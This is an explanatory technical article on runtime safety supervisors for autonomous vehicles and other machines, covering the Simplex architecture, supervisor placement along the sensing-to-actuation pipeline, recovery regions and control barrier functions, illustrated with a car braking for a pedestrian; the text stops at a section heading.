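# Where to place a runtime safety supervisor in an autonomous system

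## What is a runtime safety supervisor, and why add one?

A runtime safety supervisor is a component of an autonomous machine, such as a car, aircraft, robot arm or spacecraft. It checks what the machine is about to do during operation and can block the action or replace it with a safer one. The machine's main system, which is capable software and now often a neural network, normally chooses the actions, but nobody can prove that it will always choose safe ones. Runtime assurance is the engineering practice of limiting an unproven main system with a supervisor simple enough to trust and a fallback, which is whatever the machine does when the supervisor rejects an action. For example, a car might brake to a stop, and an aircraft might level its wings and pull up. The tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) lists uses in road vehicles, walking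 robots, air traffic control, spacecraft and manipulator arms.

### From pixels to brake pressure

An autonomous car turns sensor data into actuator commands, such as braking, through a series of stages called a pipeline. Cameras produce images, lidar (a laser scanner) produces clouds of points in space, and radar measures distances and closing speeds. Perception software converts this data into a list of objects. One entry might describe a stationary pedestrian 40 m ahead, with a confidence of 0.97. Prediction software then assigns each object one or more paths it may follow over the next few seconds.

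The planner takes the object list, the predicted paths, a map and the route, and produces a trajectory. This is a series of timed positions for the car, so it sets the speed as well as the path. Many times a second, the controller compares the trajectory with the car's actual motion and computes a steering angle, a motor torque and a brake pressure. Actuators turn these commands into forces at the wheels.

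Robots follow much the same pattern. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, describe a cycle in which sensors measure the body and its surroundings, representations encode the measurements, models select an action, controllers compute commands and actuators apply them. They note that these functions can share a single model. If one network maps pixels directly to a trajectory, there may be no object list to inspect. They also point out that the world keeps changing during sensing and computation, so a target that was correct when the model selected it can be out of date before the robot reaches it.

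Information can also be lost when one stage passes its output to the next. Perception may be only 60% sure that a shape by the kerb is a person, but if the object list has no field for uncertainty, the list sent to the planner must either include a pedestrian or leave them out. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, argue that such losses can occur at every boundary between sensor and action, so a system made of good stages is not automatically a good system.

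### Why testing and proof leave gaps

Testing the main system before use can't practically replace a supervisor when the acceptable failure rate is very low. In commercial aviation, a failure counts as "extremely improbable" at a probability of 10⁻⁹, which Hobbs and colleagues interpret as one in a billion flight hours, and designers have to address any dangerous failure more likely than that. Supporting such a rate with 95% confidence by testing alone takes about three billion hours without a failure. A thousand aircraft flying continuously would need about 340 years to reach that total, and strictly speaking, a software update restarts the count.

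Tests on parts of the system are cheaper, but even a high detection rate on a test set doesn't show whether the detector missed parked bicycles or people in front of a fast car, or how it would perform in weather that the test set lacked. Zheng and colleagues argue more generally that a strong benchmark score for one model does not establish that the whole machine behaves correctly or fails safely when conditions change. Their paper is a research agenda and doesn't measure this, but the point is hard to dispute.

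Formal verification, a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification for every permitted input, would close the gap if engineers could apply it to the whole main system. Proof methods exist for some neural controllers, but they are hard to apply to large networks. Specification is arguably the deeper problem, because nobody can write a formula over pixel values that defines what a pedestrian looks like. Zheng and colleagues also note that proving a property of one network helps only once someone has connected that property to a requirement on the system around it.

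With runtime assurance, engineers try to prove that the supervisor and fallback keep the machine safe whatever the main system outputs. This is easier than proving the main system itself safe, which they leave undone. Hobbs and colleagues note that the proof does not get harder as the main system gets more complex, and that nobody has to repeat it when the main system changes. They also warn that the supervisor raises confidence in safety but does not replace the need for some confidence in the main system to begin with.

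### Supervisors and observers

Hobbs and colleagues recount a May 2016 incident in which a student pilot passed out in an F-16 over Arizona while turning at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice in the cockpit called out "altitude" just above 11,000 feet and "pull up" at around 8,000. The instructor, watching from his own jet, radioed three times for the student to recover. Then the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the jets had carried for less than two years, rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

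The cockpit voice was an observer, a runtime monitor that only reports problems. Its warnings were correct but useless to an unconscious man. Auto GCAS was a supervisor because it could take the controls. An observer and a supervisor may run the same checking algorithm, and they differ only in whether the result can change what reaches the actuators. In a car, software that flags low perception confidence to a remote operator is an observer, but it becomes a supervisor if it is given authority over the brakes.

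The main system in the F-16 was a human pilot, and that shaped much of Auto GCAS. Hobbs and colleagues describe how the pilot can interrupt a recovery or turn the system off, and how the designers timed its interventions using a study of when pilots felt that a recovery had to begin. But the basic mechanism does not depend on a human pilot, because a supervisor of this kind works on the state of the machine and the proposed action, regardless of how the main system arrived at that action.

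### Simplex

Most later designs descend from the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in the 1990s with software upgrades in mind. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory whose research department had found a way to improve product yield with a minor software change. The technician who wrote the control code had left, the last attempt to modify it had stopped the whole process, and the line manager did not want to try again.

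The standard protection at the time was to run copies of a program on several computers and take the majority output. This does not protect against design errors, because every copy has the same bugs. It also creates what Sha and colleagues call the upgrade paradox. An improved program on a minority of the computers is always outvoted, so it has no effect, while a buggy program on the majority brings the system down. They proposed letting the redundant programs produce different outputs, as long as each meets the same safety requirements. For example, an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin work differently, but either will keep a passenger alive.

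Simplex has two controllers. A complex, new and unverified high-performance controller normally runs the machine, and a simple, verified one serves as the fallback. In the 1995 design, a trusted "safety unit" handles all communication between the new software and the rest of the system, so it can lock the new software in a safe operational state. Engineers can also give the safety unit a higher processor priority, so that a runaway program cannot take computing time away from it. The team demonstrated the design on an inverted pendulum, a pole that topples unless a controller keeps correcting it, and invited audiences to insert bugs into the controller while it ran. They report that the changes could improve the control but never degrade it. They don't say how many trials they ran, so this is more a demonstration than a measurement.

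Sha later named the principle "using simplicity to control complexity" and explains it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with a sorting program. Suppose that engineers have verified a slow sorting routine and have a fast one they cannot verify. They let the fast routine rearrange the list but not add, delete or alter items, and they set a timer. If the routine finishes in time, they check the order with a quick pass through the list. If the items are out of order, or time runs out, the slow routine sorts the list. The result is correct whichever fast routine they use.

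Steering a machine is harder in one respect, because there is often no quick test of whether a command is correct. Sha points out that a command can be clumsy or violate the designer's specification and still be harmless, as long as it leads to a state the simple controller can handle. The supervisor therefore rejects only commands that might lead outside those states. Sha cites the Boeing 777 as a working example. Its normal flight controller was new and sophisticated, while its secondary controller used control laws from the Boeing 747 that had been in service for over 25 years. The new controller should keep the aircraft within the envelope that the secondary controller can stabilise.

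A supervisor on this pattern has a monitor that reads the machine's state and the main system's proposed action, a decision rule that selects what goes to the actuators, and the fallback. Phan (2019), adapting Simplex to neural controllers, states the usual decision rule, which switches to the fallback when the main system proposes an unrecoverable action. An action is unrecoverable if within one time step it would bring the system to a state from which the fallback is not guaranteed to preserve safety.

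### The safe set and the recovery region

That rule depends on a distinction between two sets of states. The safe set contains every state in which no safety requirement is violated at that moment. For a car approaching a wall, it is every combination of position and speed in which the car has not hit the wall. Hobbs and colleagues give the awkward case: a car two feet from the wall at 100 miles per hour is still in the safe set, and no driver or computer can save it. The recovery region is the smaller set of states from which the fallback can keep the machine inside the safe set for all future time. (Terms vary in the literature. Hobbs and colleagues call the larger set the "constraint set" and reserve "safe set" for the smaller one.)

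If the machine starts inside the recovery region, the supervisor can keep it there whatever the main system proposes. At each step, the supervisor allows the main system's action only if the next state is also inside the region. Otherwise the fallback acts, and by definition it keeps the machine inside. Either way, the next step starts inside the region, and the same check applies again. Computing the edge of the region is a separate and often difficult problem.

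The argument depends on conditions that Sha says engineers must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the supervisor, the simple components run on time, and they function correctly under the faults that the designers have assumed. The trusted base is everything that has to work for the safety claim to hold. The complex and simple software may share a processor, so the trusted base can include whatever keeps them apart. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) applies the pattern to systems built on deep learning and relies on a hypervisor, a layer of software that divides one computer into isolated compartments, to limit interference through shared memory. The hypervisor is then part of the trusted base too. Timing is still a problem for the fallback. In *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems*, Adhikary and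 Dey (2026) criticize existing designs for setting no real-time deadline for bringing an endangered machine back on course.

In the 1995 paper, Sha and colleagues also assume that the state of the controlled machine is observable. This is easy to satisfy for a pendulum, because a sensor can measure its angle. But a car's relevant state includes the positions of pedestrians, and the car may have no source for those except the learned perception that worried engineers in the first place.

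### A car and a pedestrian

As an illustration, suppose a car is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a pedestrian standing in its lane. The fallback is to brake to a stop, and engineers can count on a deceleration of 6 m/s², called the assured braking.

At a constant deceleration *a*, a car at speed *v* stops after a time *v/a*, here 2.5 s. Its average speed on the way down to zero is *v*/2, here 7.5 m/s. The braking distance is the product of the two:

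*d* = *v*²/2*a* = 15²/(2 × 6) = 18.75 m

The car is in the safe set as long as there is any gap between it and the pedestrian. It is in the recovery region only if the gap is at least *v*²/2*a*, its stopping distance under full braking. At 18 m, the car is still in the safe set but outside the recovery region, because even with full braking it will hit the pedestrian at 3 m/s.

That calculation assumes the brakes take full effect immediately. Real systems take time to sense, compute and build up brake pressure. During a delay *t* the car travels a further *vt* at full speed, so it needs *vt* + *v*²/2*a* to stop. At 15 m/s, each 0.1 s of delay adds 1.5 m. If the car is exactly 18.75 m from the pedestrian when the supervisor triggers braking, a 0.1 s delay means it hits the pedestrian at about 4.2 m/s, or 15 km/h. The assured braking deceleration matters at least as much. On a slippery road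 that allows only 3 m/s², the braking distance doubles to 37.5 m, and a supervisor still set for 6 m/s² will trigger braking far too late.

Adding a supervisor to this car means choosing where in the pipeline to put it. It could check the object list, the planned trajectory or the final brake command, and each exposes different mistakes. For example, a brake command of zero looks normal unless the supervisor compares it with the gap ahead.

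The span of the safety claim is the processing between the signals the claim starts from and the output it covers. A claim that starts from the object list means only that the car will stop in time if the list is correct. If perception misses a pedestrian, the claim is still true even when the car hits her. A claim that starts from the raw sensor signals would cover that failure, but proving it requires proving something about perception.

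The remaining choice is whether commands wait for the supervisor's check. If the actuators can't act on a command until it passes, a 50 ms check adds 0.75 m to the stopping distance whenever the main system brakes. If commands go straight to the actuators and the supervisor intervenes afterwards, good braking commands are not delayed, but the car follows a bad command until the check finishes.

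## Where can the supervisor sit, and what can it catch there?

Four of the places for a supervisor lie along the pipeline and two lie outside it:

1. A sensor check reads the raw sensor data and the operating conditions, such as rain or darkness.
2. A perception check reads the object list.
3. A plan check sits between the planner and the controller and reads the planned trajectory.
4. A command check sits between the controller and the actuators and reads the steering, motor and brake commands.
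5. A separate channel runs from sensors to actuators beside the main system, with its own perception and its own way of stopping the car.
6. A mission supervisor sits above the pipeline and reads the route, the progress along it and the status of the components.

Real designs often combine several of these.

### Along the pipeline

A sensor check can catch a blocked lens, a dead lidar, or weather that the main system wasn't designed for. *Connected Dependability Cage Approach for Safe Automated Driving* (Aniculaesei, Aslam and colleagues, 2023) describes one built for an automated parcel delivery vehicle. It measures the sharpness of each camera image and classes the image as invalid below a threshold. On the test track, the team held a cloth in front of the cameras and adjusted the settings for each camera and for outdoor light. This check can't show whether the detector will recognise a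 pedestrian in a sharp image. Because it runs before the rest of the pipeline, it leaves the most time to respond and, in principle, the widest choice of fallbacks: slowing down, relying on other sensors, pulling over or stopping. In practice, a car with a blocked camera may be unable to pull over safely, because it needs the camera to do so.

A perception check looks for physically impossible object lists, such as one in which a pedestrian jumps ten metres between frames. Gautham, Rajagopala and colleagues (2020), in *Heterogeneous Runtime Verification of Safety Critical Cyber Physical Systems*, tried a similar rule on a simulated emergency braking system. Their monitor raised an alarm whenever the relative speed of the object ahead changed by more than 1 m/s between samples 0.1 s apart. They corrupted the speed twice during a run. The monitor detected the corruption, but the brake controller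 handled the false values and the car avoided the collision. If the monitor had been able to apply the brakes, it might have stopped the car when it was in no danger.

The rule also misses errors that stay the same from frame to frame, such as a distance that is always wrong by the same amount or a pedestrian who was never on the object list. Catching those errors takes a second source of information, as in the Perception Simplex design, which compares the learned detector with a simpler one. If a perception check finds a problem, the planner and controller are still available, so the car can plan a cautious route around the doubtful object or slow down for it.

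A plan check can compare the car's intended movement over the next few seconds with the predicted paths of everything on the object list. It catches a plan that would hit a listed pedestrian, but misses a pedestrian who isn't on the list or a controller that later fails to follow the plan. The fallback can be another trajectory, including one that ends at the roadside. *Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) describes a planner that chooses such a fallback from a library of stopping trajectories that engineers compute in advance. On the road, the planner selects the trajectories that fit the current speed, discards any that would hit an obstacle, and picks the best of the rest by where and when the car would stop.

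The command check is the last chance to intervene, since any earlier mistake that affects the car's motion reaches it as a command. It is well placed to catch a controller that accelerates when it should brake. But one command covers only a fraction of a second, so the check has to work out whether the fallback could still stop the car afterwards. Barrier functions do this mathematically, by limiting each command so that the machine can't leave its recovery region. If the check takes obstacle positions from the main system's object list, it still lets the car hit a pedestrian who is missing from that list. The command check also has the crudest fallbacks, usually hard braking, because little time is left to plan a route to the roadside.

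How much time an early check saves depends on the pipeline. Suppose perception takes 100 ms, planning 100 ms and control 20 ms. Corrupt camera data then takes 220 ms to turn into a bad command, and at 15 m/s the car travels 3.3 m in that time. A sensor check that catches the problem immediately lets the system respond most of that distance earlier. This helps only with faults that begin early, since a bad plan can't be caught until the planner has produced it.

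### A separate channel

All four checks along the pipeline depend on the main system's perception unless engineers give them another source, while a separate channel has its own perception. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018), from a group at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, describes how a main channel and a supervisor channel could share responsibility for a car.

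In their design, the supervisor channel has its own extra sensors and runs two loops. One checks the main system for critical errors and switches control when it detects them. The other continuously analyses the scene and plans a safe manoeuvre, so that one is ready when control switches. The two channels share the brakes, steering and other basic machinery. The group wants the supervisor to do more than brake, because stopping can be dangerous in the fast lane of a motorway or in a tunnel.

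They divide the causes of dangerous events into hardware faults, design faults, performance limitations (such as missing an object in certain conditions) and events outside the system, such as a careless driver in another car. Responsibility then falls as follows:

- The main system deals with outside events and with faults in the vehicle itself, such as a flat tyre.
- Both channels look for hardware and design faults in the main system, which checks itself while the supervisor checks it from outside.
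- The main system also watches the supervisor, through a "live" signal that stops if the supervisor fails. The car must then bring itself to a safe state.
- Neither channel has the job of detecting shared-cause failures, which defeat both at once. Engineers have to prevent those at the design stage.
- Performance limitations are an open question for both channels.

That last entry includes the undetected pedestrian. Törngren and colleagues think simpler, more defensive perception in the supervisor might catch some of what the main system misses, but might also react to objects that aren't there. They conclude that the supervisor can't be expected to overcome all of the main system's limitations, or at least that the question needs more research.

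The rule for switching control uses two kinds of constraint. Internal constraints concern the health of the main system and are broken by error flags, overdue messages, or a car that departs from its own planned trajectory. External constraints require the estimated risk from the traffic scene over the next Δ*t* seconds to stay below a limit, *R*(Δ*t*) < *R*max. If the car breaks an external constraint in ordinary traffic, the supervisor treats this as evidence of a hidden error in the main system and takes over. If another road user causes the danger, the main system responds first, and the supervisor takes over only if the main system does not carry out its safety manoeuvre or develops an internal error during it.

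The two kinds of constraint partly fill each other's gaps, but the group found it difficult to write constraints that cover every relevant danger. Their position paper reports no experiments.

The delivery vehicle of Aniculaesei and colleagues is a cruder example of the same idea, and it has been run on a test track. The camera check is one part of their "dependability cage". Another part uses the current speed and steering angle to compute the area the vehicle needs for braking, then adds a fixed margin. If the lidar finds an obstacle inside this zone, the cage triggers an emergency stop. It doesn't need to recognise a pedestrian, because any solid object counts. Only a human can then release the brake, either from a remote control centre or in the vehicle. Where the road is narrow, for example, the remote operator can switch to a slower driving mode with a smaller zone so that the vehicle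 can get through.

The team drove the full-size vehicle towards static obstacles at about 5 to 20 km/h and adjusted the zone until the vehicle stopped at least 1 m short. The vehicle could also drive several laps without stopping needlessly. The team doesn't report the number of runs and left moving obstacles for later work. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so the 54 km/h car from the earlier example needs about seven times the braking distance of a vehicle at 20 km/h, and it must detect obstacles reliably over that whole distance. Even on the track, the software did not always distinguish the road surface from real obstacles in the lidar data. The cage also uses the vehicle's ordinary lidar, so a lidar fault could make both the cage and any part of the main system that relies on the same sensor fail.

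### Above the pipeline

A mission supervisor handles problems that checking any single trajectory would miss. Krook and colleagues built one as the top-level program in a research vehicle. It requests routes, selects which planner the controller follows, and receives failure reports. If the GPS fails or a route planner can't find a path, it activates the safe-stop planner described above. If that fails too, it triggers emergency braking. The car may then stop in a live lane, but the team considers this safer than driving on with critical failures.

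A model checker, which explores all the states a model can reach, verified that the supervisor's switching logic meets its requirements, such as making a safe stop only after an error. In simulations and real experiments, the vehicle drove between two car parks and came to a safe stop after losing GPS. The proof assumes that the other components behave as the model describes, for instance that the emergency brake can always stop the car. This supervisor acts on failures that components report, so it would not catch a detector missing a pedestrian, because the detector would not report a failure.

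In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) study a different kind of fault, in which every manoeuvre is safe but the journey breaks a mission requirement. In a highway simulator, they injected faults that made the car skip a required checkpoint, enter a restricted area, or use up its fuel budget before reaching the goal. Their supervisor simulates each command several steps ahead before the car carries it out. If any predicted step breaks a driving-safety limit or a mission requirement, the supervisor rejects the command, and a fallback slows the car and keeps it in its lane.

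Each method ran 108 times under the same faults and traffic conditions. The faulty planner alone completed 44% of its missions, and adding the mission supervisor raised this to 73%. The mission supervisor detected the mission fault in 59% of runs and cut the rate of restricted-area violations from 31% to 15%. Three supervisors that checked only driving safety detected none of the mission faults, and 40% to 48% of their missions succeeded.

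The zero was nearly guaranteed, because those three supervisors never received the checkpoints, restricted areas or budget. A more informative result comes from a monitor that read the mission data but checked only the current state. It detected 41% of the faults, yet mission success stayed at 44% because it often reacted too late to save the mission. Looking ahead mattered as much as having the right data. The success rate was 52% with one step of prediction, 54% with two and 72% with four.

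Prediction caused needless interventions. In runs without injected faults, the supervisor rejected 8% of acceptable commands with four steps of prediction, 11% with six, and 2% with eight. The erratic pattern suggests a small sample. The fallback was also a weak point. It activated in all 30 failed missions that Tsai and Hariri analysed but rescued none of them, and 24 of those missions also involved a driving-safety failure.

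### Five faults, six positions

The table below shows whether a supervisor in each of the six positions would catch each of five faults in the car from the running example. The entries are inferred from what each supervisor reads, not from tests. They assume that the separate channel has its own obstacle detector and the first four supervisors do not. They also assume that every supervisor runs on different hardware from the main system and has a timer to detect overdue messages.

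| Supervisor | Pedestrian undetected | Pedestrian placed 5 m too far away | Plan crosses the pedestrian's path | Controller accelerates when told to brake | Main computer stops responding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor check | Only if bad sensor data is the cause | Only if bad sensor data is the cause | No | No | No, the sensors still work |
| Perception check | No | Only if the position jumps | No | No | Yes, the object list is overdue |
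| Plan check | No | No, but a 5 m margin would absorb the error | Yes | No, the plan is correct | Yes, the plan is overdue |
| Command check | No | No, but a 5 m margin would absorb the error | Yes, but later | Yes | Yes, the command is overdue |
| Separate channel | Yes, if its own sensors and software detect her | Yes, if it measures the distance correctly | Yes, from the plan or from the closing gap | Yes, once the car's motion shows it | Yes, and it can drive the car to a stop |
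| Mission supervisor | No | No | No | Only if a component reports the fault | Yes, the status message is overdue |

Almost every check misses an undetected pedestrian, and one recorded at the wrong distance is nearly as hard to catch. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and a pedestrian is 13.75 m away, but the object list puts her at 18.75 m. With the assured braking of 6 m/s², a plan check or command check correctly calculates from the listed distance that the car can just stop in time. If the car brakes fully at that moment, it reaches her at √(15² − 2 × 6 × 13.75) ≈ 7.7 m/s, or 28 km/h.

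A timer is enough to detect that the main computer has stopped responding, but providing a fallback is harder. A supervisor that checks plans can supply a stopping trajectory, but nothing can follow it if the controller ran on the failed computer. A supervisor that checks commands needs a working connection to the brakes that bypasses the failed computer.

Experiments cover parts of this table. In *STPA-driven Multilevel Runtime Monitoring for In-time Hazard Detection*, Gautham, Bakirtzis and colleagues (2022) placed monitors at several levels of a simulated emergency braking system. They decided what to monitor and where using system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method that starts from losses such as a collision, identifies the control actions that could lead to them, and then looks for the causes of each action. Data monitors checked inputs and outputs, network monitors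 checked the messages between components, and functional monitors checked whether each controller behaved correctly. All the monitors were observers, so the study covers only detection.

The team then injected two faults. In one, the brake controller applied the brakes but sent the wrong status to the speed controller, which kept the throttle open. After 4 seconds, the gap to the object ahead had fallen to 1.9 m, below the safe minimum of 2.4 m. A monitor on the brake controller compared the car's deceleration with the reported status and found the mismatch well before then. The monitor on the speed controller found nothing because the speed controller was responding correctly to a false input, and the network monitor found nothing because the messages travelled normally. This fault, which resembles the fourth one in the table, shows that a monitor can miss a fault just one component away.

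In the other scenario, a malicious device flooded the car's internal network with messages, delaying the distance and speed data sent to the brake controller. The network monitor detected the delay first. The monitor on the brake controller caught it much later, when the car should already have been slowing down and wasn't. Gautham and colleagues had argued in a 2020 paper that a monitor at one level typically misses an attack at another. The later result suggests that such a monitor may catch the attack once the effects spread, but with less time to respond.

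Each of these scenarios is a single simulated case, with no detection or false-alarm rates. Tsai and Hariri ran many more trials, but injected faults only into mission commands. Neither study tests the same set of faults at all six supervisor positions.

### Doer, checker and fallback

Car makers also have to decide how to combine the positions. The Autonomous, an industry community that the safety-software company TTTech Auto started in 2019, set up a working group in 2021 to compare architectures for cars that drive without the driver's attention. Fraunhofer's *Architectures for Safe Automated Driving* (2024) summarises the group's first report. The group sorted the designs into three families: monolithic designs with a single channel, symmetric designs with several equivalent channels, and asymmetric designs whose channels do different jobs. It judged them on availability, reliability,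 scalability, simplicity, cybersecurity and the safety of the intended function, which covers dangers that arise without a component failing.

The designs it rated most suitable all use a pattern called doer/checker/fallback. The doer is the main system, the checker is the supervisor's monitor, and the fallback is a third unit that can stop the car. The ratings are qualitative judgements. Fraunhofer says that making the subsystems sufficiently independent is a key challenge in building such a car.

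Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues (2026), in *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems*, put numbers on four designs from the group's selection, for a car that drives itself on motorways:

- In the channel-wise design, one checker examines the trajectories of both the doer and the fallback against its own model of the surroundings. This combines a plan check with the independent perception of a separate channel.
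- In the layer-wise design, the doer and the fallback each have their own checker.
- In AD-EYE, which Mohan and Törngren of the KTH group proposed, a supervisor with simplified perception sets limits on the doer and hands control to a fallback if the doer breaks them. Nothing checks the fallback.
- In triple redundancy, three complete channels with different software vote on what to do.

In all four, a stored emergency manoeuvre is the last resort when no channel has an acceptable output.

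The study uses a mathematical model of how component failures add up over time. In the model, every complex component, including the checkers, fails on average once in 100,000 hours, and the simple units that select or vote fail on average once in a million hours. In the baseline case, 30% of failed complex components produce wrong outputs and the rest stop producing output. The stored manoeuvre succeeds 85% of the time in that case.

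The layer-wise design was the safest over the 35,000 operating hours plotted, followed by the channel-wise design. Triple redundancy was best at keeping the car in service as long as its healthy channels seldom disagreed. If they disagreed more often, about once in 10,000 hours, it was the worst at both safety and staying in service, because each failed vote triggered the stored manoeuvre, which sometimes fails.

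Over an unlimited time, the ranking changes. AD-EYE is the most likely to end in a safe stop, followed by the channel-wise design, while the layer-wise design drops to about the level of triple redundancy with little disagreement. The reason is a policy choice about when to stop. The channel-wise car begins an emergency stop after any single failure of its doer, checker or fallback. The layer-wise car can keep driving after losing its fallback, which leaves it exposed if something else fails. *The Safety Shell* (2023) surveys existing methods and finds the same tension. It reports that handling such problems on the road can't increase safety enough without seriously reducing how often the car can continue its journey, and it proposes another multi-channel design as a remedy.

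The model includes no repairs, so these long-run results are less meaningful. A private car driven for an hour a day would take about 96 years to reach 35,000 hours, and its owner would presumably have it serviced before then. The average time before a car goes out of service can also be misleading. For AD-EYE, it rises when more failures produce wrong outputs instead of none, partly because a faulty fallback can go unnoticed while the car keeps driving.

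Drago and colleagues took their parameter values from preliminary estimates and from guidelines agreed with the working group. Two of the five authors work at TTTech Auto, which has a commercial interest in the doer/checker/fallback pattern. Wood (2023) reports that the company had completed a demonstrator of the pattern with the perception-software firm LeddarTech. The model's most consequential assumption may be that a checker fails as often as the main system it checks. The team had no data to justify different rates, and equal rates keep the comparison fair, but they leave out the main argument for a Simplex-style supervisor, that engineers can make it simpler and more reliable than the system it supervises.

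## How are control commands checked?

When a command would take the machine outside its recovery region, a switching supervisor discards the command and lets the fallback act, while a filtering supervisor keeps as much of the command as it safely can.

### Switching to the fallback

The car in the running example is travelling at 15 m/s towards a pedestrian, with an assured braking of 6 m/s². If the supervisor checks a command every 0.1 s and the main system proposes to hold its speed, the car will travel 1.5 m before the next check and then need 18.75 m to stop (ignoring any delay in the brakes). The supervisor therefore accepts the command if the gap is at least 20.25 m. If the main system proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s² instead, the car will be slightly faster and closer at the next check, so the gap must be at least 20.76 m. For a proposal to brake fully, the gap must be at least 18.75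 m.

Real actuators don't deliver exactly what the controller asks for. If the acceleration can be off by up to 1 m/s² either way, a command to hold 15 m/s could leave the car at any speed from 14.9 to 15.1 m/s. The supervisor has to consider every state the car could reach before the next check (the reachable set) and hand over control if any of them lies outside the recovery region. Here that raises the threshold from 20.25 m to 20.51 m. The reachable set is much harder to compute for a machine with more complicated motion, and as Zheng and colleagues note, the analysis has to fit within the computing time available between checks. *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes a method that takes less computation. Engineers shrink the recovery region in advance by the furthest the state could move in one time step, and the supervisor then checks only whether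 the current state is inside the smaller region.

The car's recovery region has a simple formula because stopping distance depends only on speed and braking, but there is no such formula for an aircraft above mountains. The supervisor can instead simulate the fallback from the state the proposed command would lead to. Hobbs and colleagues explain that this simulation can be short, provided it ends in a state where the machine can stay safe indefinitely. A car might end stationary in a safe place, and an aircraft, which can't stop, might end in a holding circle clear of the terrain. Simulation also works better when the surroundings change, because the supervisor can update its inputs without recomputing the whole region. But long predictions are more sensitive to noise, and a simulation that only examines points along the trajectory can miss a collision between two of them. Mehmood, Sheikhi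 and colleagues (2021) prove in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* that the fallback doesn't need to be verified in advance, because the supervisor checks each recovery individually.

Switching lets the main system keep control until almost the last moment. *A Barrier Certificate-Based Simplex Architecture for Systems With Approximate and Hybrid Dynamics* measured this on simulated microgrids (small local power networks) with neural controllers. On average, control passed to the fallback only a few control periods before a safety violation would have occurred. But the intervention is abrupt. The car above goes from holding its speed to full braking in a single step, and if the supervisor returns control too soon, the car can flip back and forth between the two controllers. Hobbs and colleagues point out that this wears out actuators and makes the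 ride unpleasant.

### Changing the command as little as possible

A filter avoids the jump by limiting commands gradually as the car approaches the edge of its recovery region. It needs a number that measures how far away the edge is. For the car, that can be the gap *d* minus the braking distance:

*h* = *d* − *v*²/2*a*

This is the distance the car would have to spare if it braked fully now. The recovery region is every state with *h* ≥ 0, and the aim is to keep the car inside it, which mathematicians call making the region invariant:

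if *h* ≥ 0 now, then *h* ≥ 0 at every later time.

For a region with a smooth edge, it's enough that *h* never decreases while the car is exactly on the edge, so d*h*/d*t* ≥ 0 whenever *h* = 0. But a rule that applies only on the edge would have no effect until the car got there. A control barrier function replaces it with a condition that applies throughout the region:

d*h*/d*t* ≥ −*αh*

The spare distance may shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left. With *α* = 1 per second, 20 m to spare can shrink by up to 20 m/s, 5 m by up to 5 m/s, and nothing by nothing, so *h* can't become negative. (The general theory allows any strictly increasing function of *h* that is zero at zero in place of *αh*.)

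To turn this into a limit on the command, let *u* be the commanded acceleration, with negative values for braking. The pedestrian is standing still, so the gap shrinks at speed *v*, and the speed changes at rate *u*:

d*h*/d*t* = −*v* − *vu*/*a* = −*v*(1 + *u*/*a*)

Putting this into the barrier condition and rearranging gives

*u* ≤ *a*(*αh*/*v* − 1)

At 15 m/s with a gap of 40 m, the car has 21.25 m to spare. With *α* = 1 per second, it may accelerate at up to 6 × (21.25/15 − 1) = 2.5 m/s². If the gap is 25 m, it has 6.25 m to spare and must brake at 3.5 m/s² or more. The table shows the highest permitted acceleration, in m/s², at 15 m/s for other gaps and values of *α*.

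| Gap to the pedestrian | *α* = 0.5 per second | *α* = 1 per second | *α* = 2 per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | −1.75 | +2.5 | +11 |
| 33.75 m | −3 | 0 | +6 |
| 25 m | −4.75 | −3.5 | −1 |
| 18.75 m | −6 | −6 | −6 |

The smaller *α* is, the earlier and more gently the car brakes. With *α* = 1, the filter starts slowing a car commanded to hold 15 m/s when the gap falls below 33.75 m, whereas the switching supervisor waits until 20.25 m. Early braking is more comfortable, but it may needlessly override a main system that was about to slow down anyway, so designers have to choose *α* to balance the two.

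The filter then picks the permitted command closest to the one the main system wanted. Written generally, for a machine with state *x* and a desired command *u*₀, it solves

minimise ‖*u* − *u*₀‖² subject to ∇*h*(*x*)·(*f*(*x*) + *g*(*x*)*u*) ≥ −*αh*(*x*), with *u* in *U*.

Here *f* describes how the state changes without any command, *g* describes the effect of the command, and *U* is the set of commands that the actuators can deliver. The left side of the constraint is d*h*/d*t*. The filter minimises a squared distance under constraints that are linear in *u*, so the problem is a quadratic program, which standard software solves quickly. With one pedestrian and only acceleration to choose, the filter needs no solver, because it only has to reduce any command above the limit to the limit and pass the rest unchanged. The general form is useful when the filter has to adjust steering and braking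 together or respect several constraints at once.

Finding a suitable *h* is the difficult part. Setting *h* = *d*, the obvious choice, doesn't work because d*h*/d*t* = −*v* does not include the command, so the filter would have nothing to adjust. Engineers also have to show that there is always an available command that satisfies the condition. This is easy for the car because full braking makes d*h*/d*t* zero, which is allowed everywhere in the recovery region.

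That guarantee doesn't hold outside the region. At a gap of 18 m, the formula requires braking at 6.3 m/s², more than the assured 6 m/s², so the quadratic program may have no solution. Hobbs and colleagues recommend keeping a fallback for such cases, even though a filter doesn't otherwise need one. A real design would also subtract a safety margin from *d*, because *h* as written is still zero when the car has stopped with its bumper touching the pedestrian.

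### Giving control back

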